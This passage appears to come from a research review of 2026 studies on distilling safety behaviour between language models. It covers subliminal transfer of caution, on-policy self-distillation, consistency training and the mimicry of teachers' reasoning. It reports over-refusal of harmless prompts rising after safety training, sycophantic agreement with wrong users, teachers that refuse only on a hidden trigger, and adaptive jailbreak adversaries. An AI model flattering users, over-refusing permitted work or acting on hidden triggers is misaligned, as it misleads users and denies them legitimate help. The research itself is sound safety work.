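Other dispositions can also pass from a teacher to a student of a different family, even through data unrelated to safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people to meet a business objective. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and students from three other model families were trained only on the correct answers. The test was ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm.

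Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 58.7% and 31.0%. The two teachers would have chosen differently at about 2% of the tokens in the answers. Leaving those tokens out of the loss cut the gap between the two results from 23.5 points to 9.5 for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not shrink either gap much.

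This resembles subliminal learning between different models. It also partly answers an earlier question, since students of the cautious teacher became more cautious than they were before distillation. The drawback was that they also chose the practical option less often when only property was at risk. A second teacher, based on a Mistral model, had weaker effects and hardly changed Granite. Neither teacher consistently shifted refusals of harmful requests, so a student can take on its teacher's caution in one kind of decision without taking on its refusals.

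Refusals that depend on a narrow condition appear especially hard to pass on through text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studies teachers that refuse only when a hidden trigger is present. These teachers refused almost perfectly when triggered, but students trained on their text inherited little of the behaviour. Students trained on soft labels could inherit substantially more.

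### Training on the student's own answers

Several groups in 2026 tried to avoid the damage by having the student write the answers first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for where in an answer safety is decided by comparing a model's next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction in its prompt, using harmful answers the model itself had written. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after the thirtieth. Imitating a whole text spreads the training signal far beyond these early tokens.

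Their method uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt with an added instruction, which encourages refusal if the prompt is harmful and helpfulness if it is not.
3. The teacher computes its probabilities for every next token of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student behaves as if it had the instruction.

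To choose the instruction for harmful prompts, they tried 30 candidates on the frozen model and kept the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They compared the result with two kinds of training on fixed text. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Text by an external teacher | Text by the model itself | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
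| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

Training on safe answers from an external teacher made Qwen3-8B less safe, as it had with o1-mini. The other four models improved, but they had started out much less safe. Averaged over all five, replacing the external teacher's text with the model's own lowered the harmful rate by 24 points, and on-policy training lowered it by another 5. Part of the 24-point drop may come from the instruction to refuse, which the model had when it wrote its own text.

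Safety training also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. The average share refused rose from 0.7% to 7.0% with on-policy training, and to 9.9% with training on fixed text of the models' own. Fu and colleagues also ran four families of tests that search for prompts a model handles badly. On-policy training did better than the model's own fixed text in 13 of 20 combinations of model and test family. It reduced two models' failures to zero in one family, but in the most demanding family it did worse than fixed text on three of the five models.

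### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used it against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The teacher, again a frozen copy of the student, sees a plain multiple-choice question x. The student sees a version x′ in which the user asserts a wrong answer. The student writes a response y, and each of its tokens contributes

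δ = log s(y | x′) − log t(y | x)

where s and t are the probabilities that student and teacher give to that token after the same preceding text. If the user's claim makes the student give answer C a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives it 10%, then δ is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely. Averaged over the student's own text, δ is a KL divergence with the two models in the reverse of the usual order, KL(s ‖ t).

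The user's claim is a shortcut like those that misled the image classifiers, and the paired prompts vary it in a way that shows it is irrelevant. Before either kind of training, the three models that Han and colleagues tested adopted the user's wrong answer on new questions 15.4% of the time. Training on fixed texts reduced this to 11.2%, and on-policy training reduced it to 8.1%.

They also trained models to treat a disguised harmful request like a plain one. Training on fixed texts and training on-policy both brought failures close to zero on a fixed set of new prompts. But when an automated adversary adapted to each trained model, it succeeded on about 12% and 4% of the harmful requests against two Qwen models trained on fixed texts, and on 0% and 1% against the same models trained on-policy. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted the adversary about equally well after either training, but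 the version trained on fixed texts refused many more harmless requests and lost most of its ability in mathematics and science.

In a third experiment, the teacher's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as a choking hazard for small children, that was missing from the student's prompt. The student had to learn to raise such facts unprompted, and was tested on subject areas not covered in training. On-policy training worked better than training on fixed texts for two models and equally well for the third. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, became overcautious about some harmless requests.

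### What a student cannot learn from its own text

On-policy training reduces the compounding mistakes that can affect grid controllers, but the student still depends on behaviour it already has. Han and colleagues concede that their method adds no new knowledge. If no prompt makes the model behave well, it cannot act as its own teacher.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, derive a related limit. When training minimizes KL(s ‖ t), the push on the student's logit for token j is

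sⱼ · (fⱼ − f̄), with fⱼ = log(tⱼ/sⱼ)

where f̄ is the average of f under the student's probabilities. The factor sⱼ makes the push small for tokens the student hardly considers. Suppose there are only two options, to refuse or to comply, and the teacher refuses with a probability of 90%. If the student's probability of refusing is 30%, the push towards refusal is 0.64. If it is 0.1%, the push is 0.009, about 70 times weaker, although this student needs more correction. The usual order, KL(t ‖ s), gives a push of tⱼ − sⱼ, which is 0.6 for the first student and 0.9 for the second. Fu and colleagues used an equal mixture of the two.

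A student can be better aligned than its teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher that refuses every request, even harmless ones, by adding a fixed "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations. The student was trained on its own answers to just 100 harmful prompts, with a loss that counted only 50 tokens typical of refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while its average score on general tasks went from 68.9 to 69.2. Two Llama models improved less, one from 5.3% to 4.1% and the other from 3.8% to 3.5%.

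The rules "refuse everything" and "refuse harmful requests" lead to the same answer on harmful prompts. The student's initial weights already made it likely to help with harmless requests, and such light training didn't change that. This underspecification helped the developer because the student's inductive bias was better than the teacher's rule of refusing everything.

Prompt formats absent from training expose a different weakness. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired a Llama-2-7B model that complied with 62% of harmful prompts after training on harmful data. The original model was the teacher on harmful prompts, and the damaged model was the teacher on the database task it had also learned. Despite the paper's title, its algorithm computes the loss on fixed texts. All distillation used the model's own chat format.

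| Prompt format | Original model, harmful answers | Repaired student, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own chat format | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Minimal format | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| Custom format | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The student closely resembled its teacher in all three formats, although it was trained in only one. The teacher has the same weakness in the minimal format, so the student's high rate there isn't evidence that it failed to generalize.

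### Do distilled reasoning models judge as their teacher does?

Beyond single decisions such as refusals, researchers have asked whether students that copy a teacher's written reasoning come to weigh problems as the teacher does. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with six students distilled from its text. They measured how closely the length of each model's reasoning correlated with the time people needed for the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for comparable models without this distillation. The students were still more accurate than the comparable models (90.0% of answers correct against 85.7%).

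The students' pattern of effort was also no closer to the teacher's. Its correlation with the teacher's was 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the undistilled models, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Hu and colleagues explain the loss by a "linear inflation law", under which students multiply the length of their reasoning by about 2.4 regardless of difficulty. This cannot fully explain the loss, because they calculated the correlations from the logarithm of length. Multiplying every length by the same number only adds a constant to the logarithm, which leaves a correlation unchanged. The students must also have changed how they divided their effort between problems.

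By contrast, *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models inherit their teachers' habits, and that they explore, check their work and overthink more than the models they started from. The two findings are compatible if students learn what careful reasoning looks like without learning which problems need it.

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) took distilled models' answers to new mathematics and science questions and computed the probability that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student each gave to every sentence. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. They called a sentence boosted if the teacher and the original student gave it about the same probability but the distilled student's probability clearly differed, usually because it was higher.

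These two kinds together made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. Boosted sentences soon became common too, so distillation had also strengthened habits the student already had. In the smaller models, boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The student's own tendencies therefore still shaped its reasoning on new questions, even after it had learned to begin its answers like its teacher.

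There is less evidence on moral judgement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32.0% of harmless prompts in a test of machine ethics, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models also agreed with stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%) but gave toxic answers only slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%). Because the paper compares them with ordinary models, not with their teacher, these figures do not show whether they copied the teacher's judgements or departed from them. Asking the teacher and its students the same moral questions would show which.
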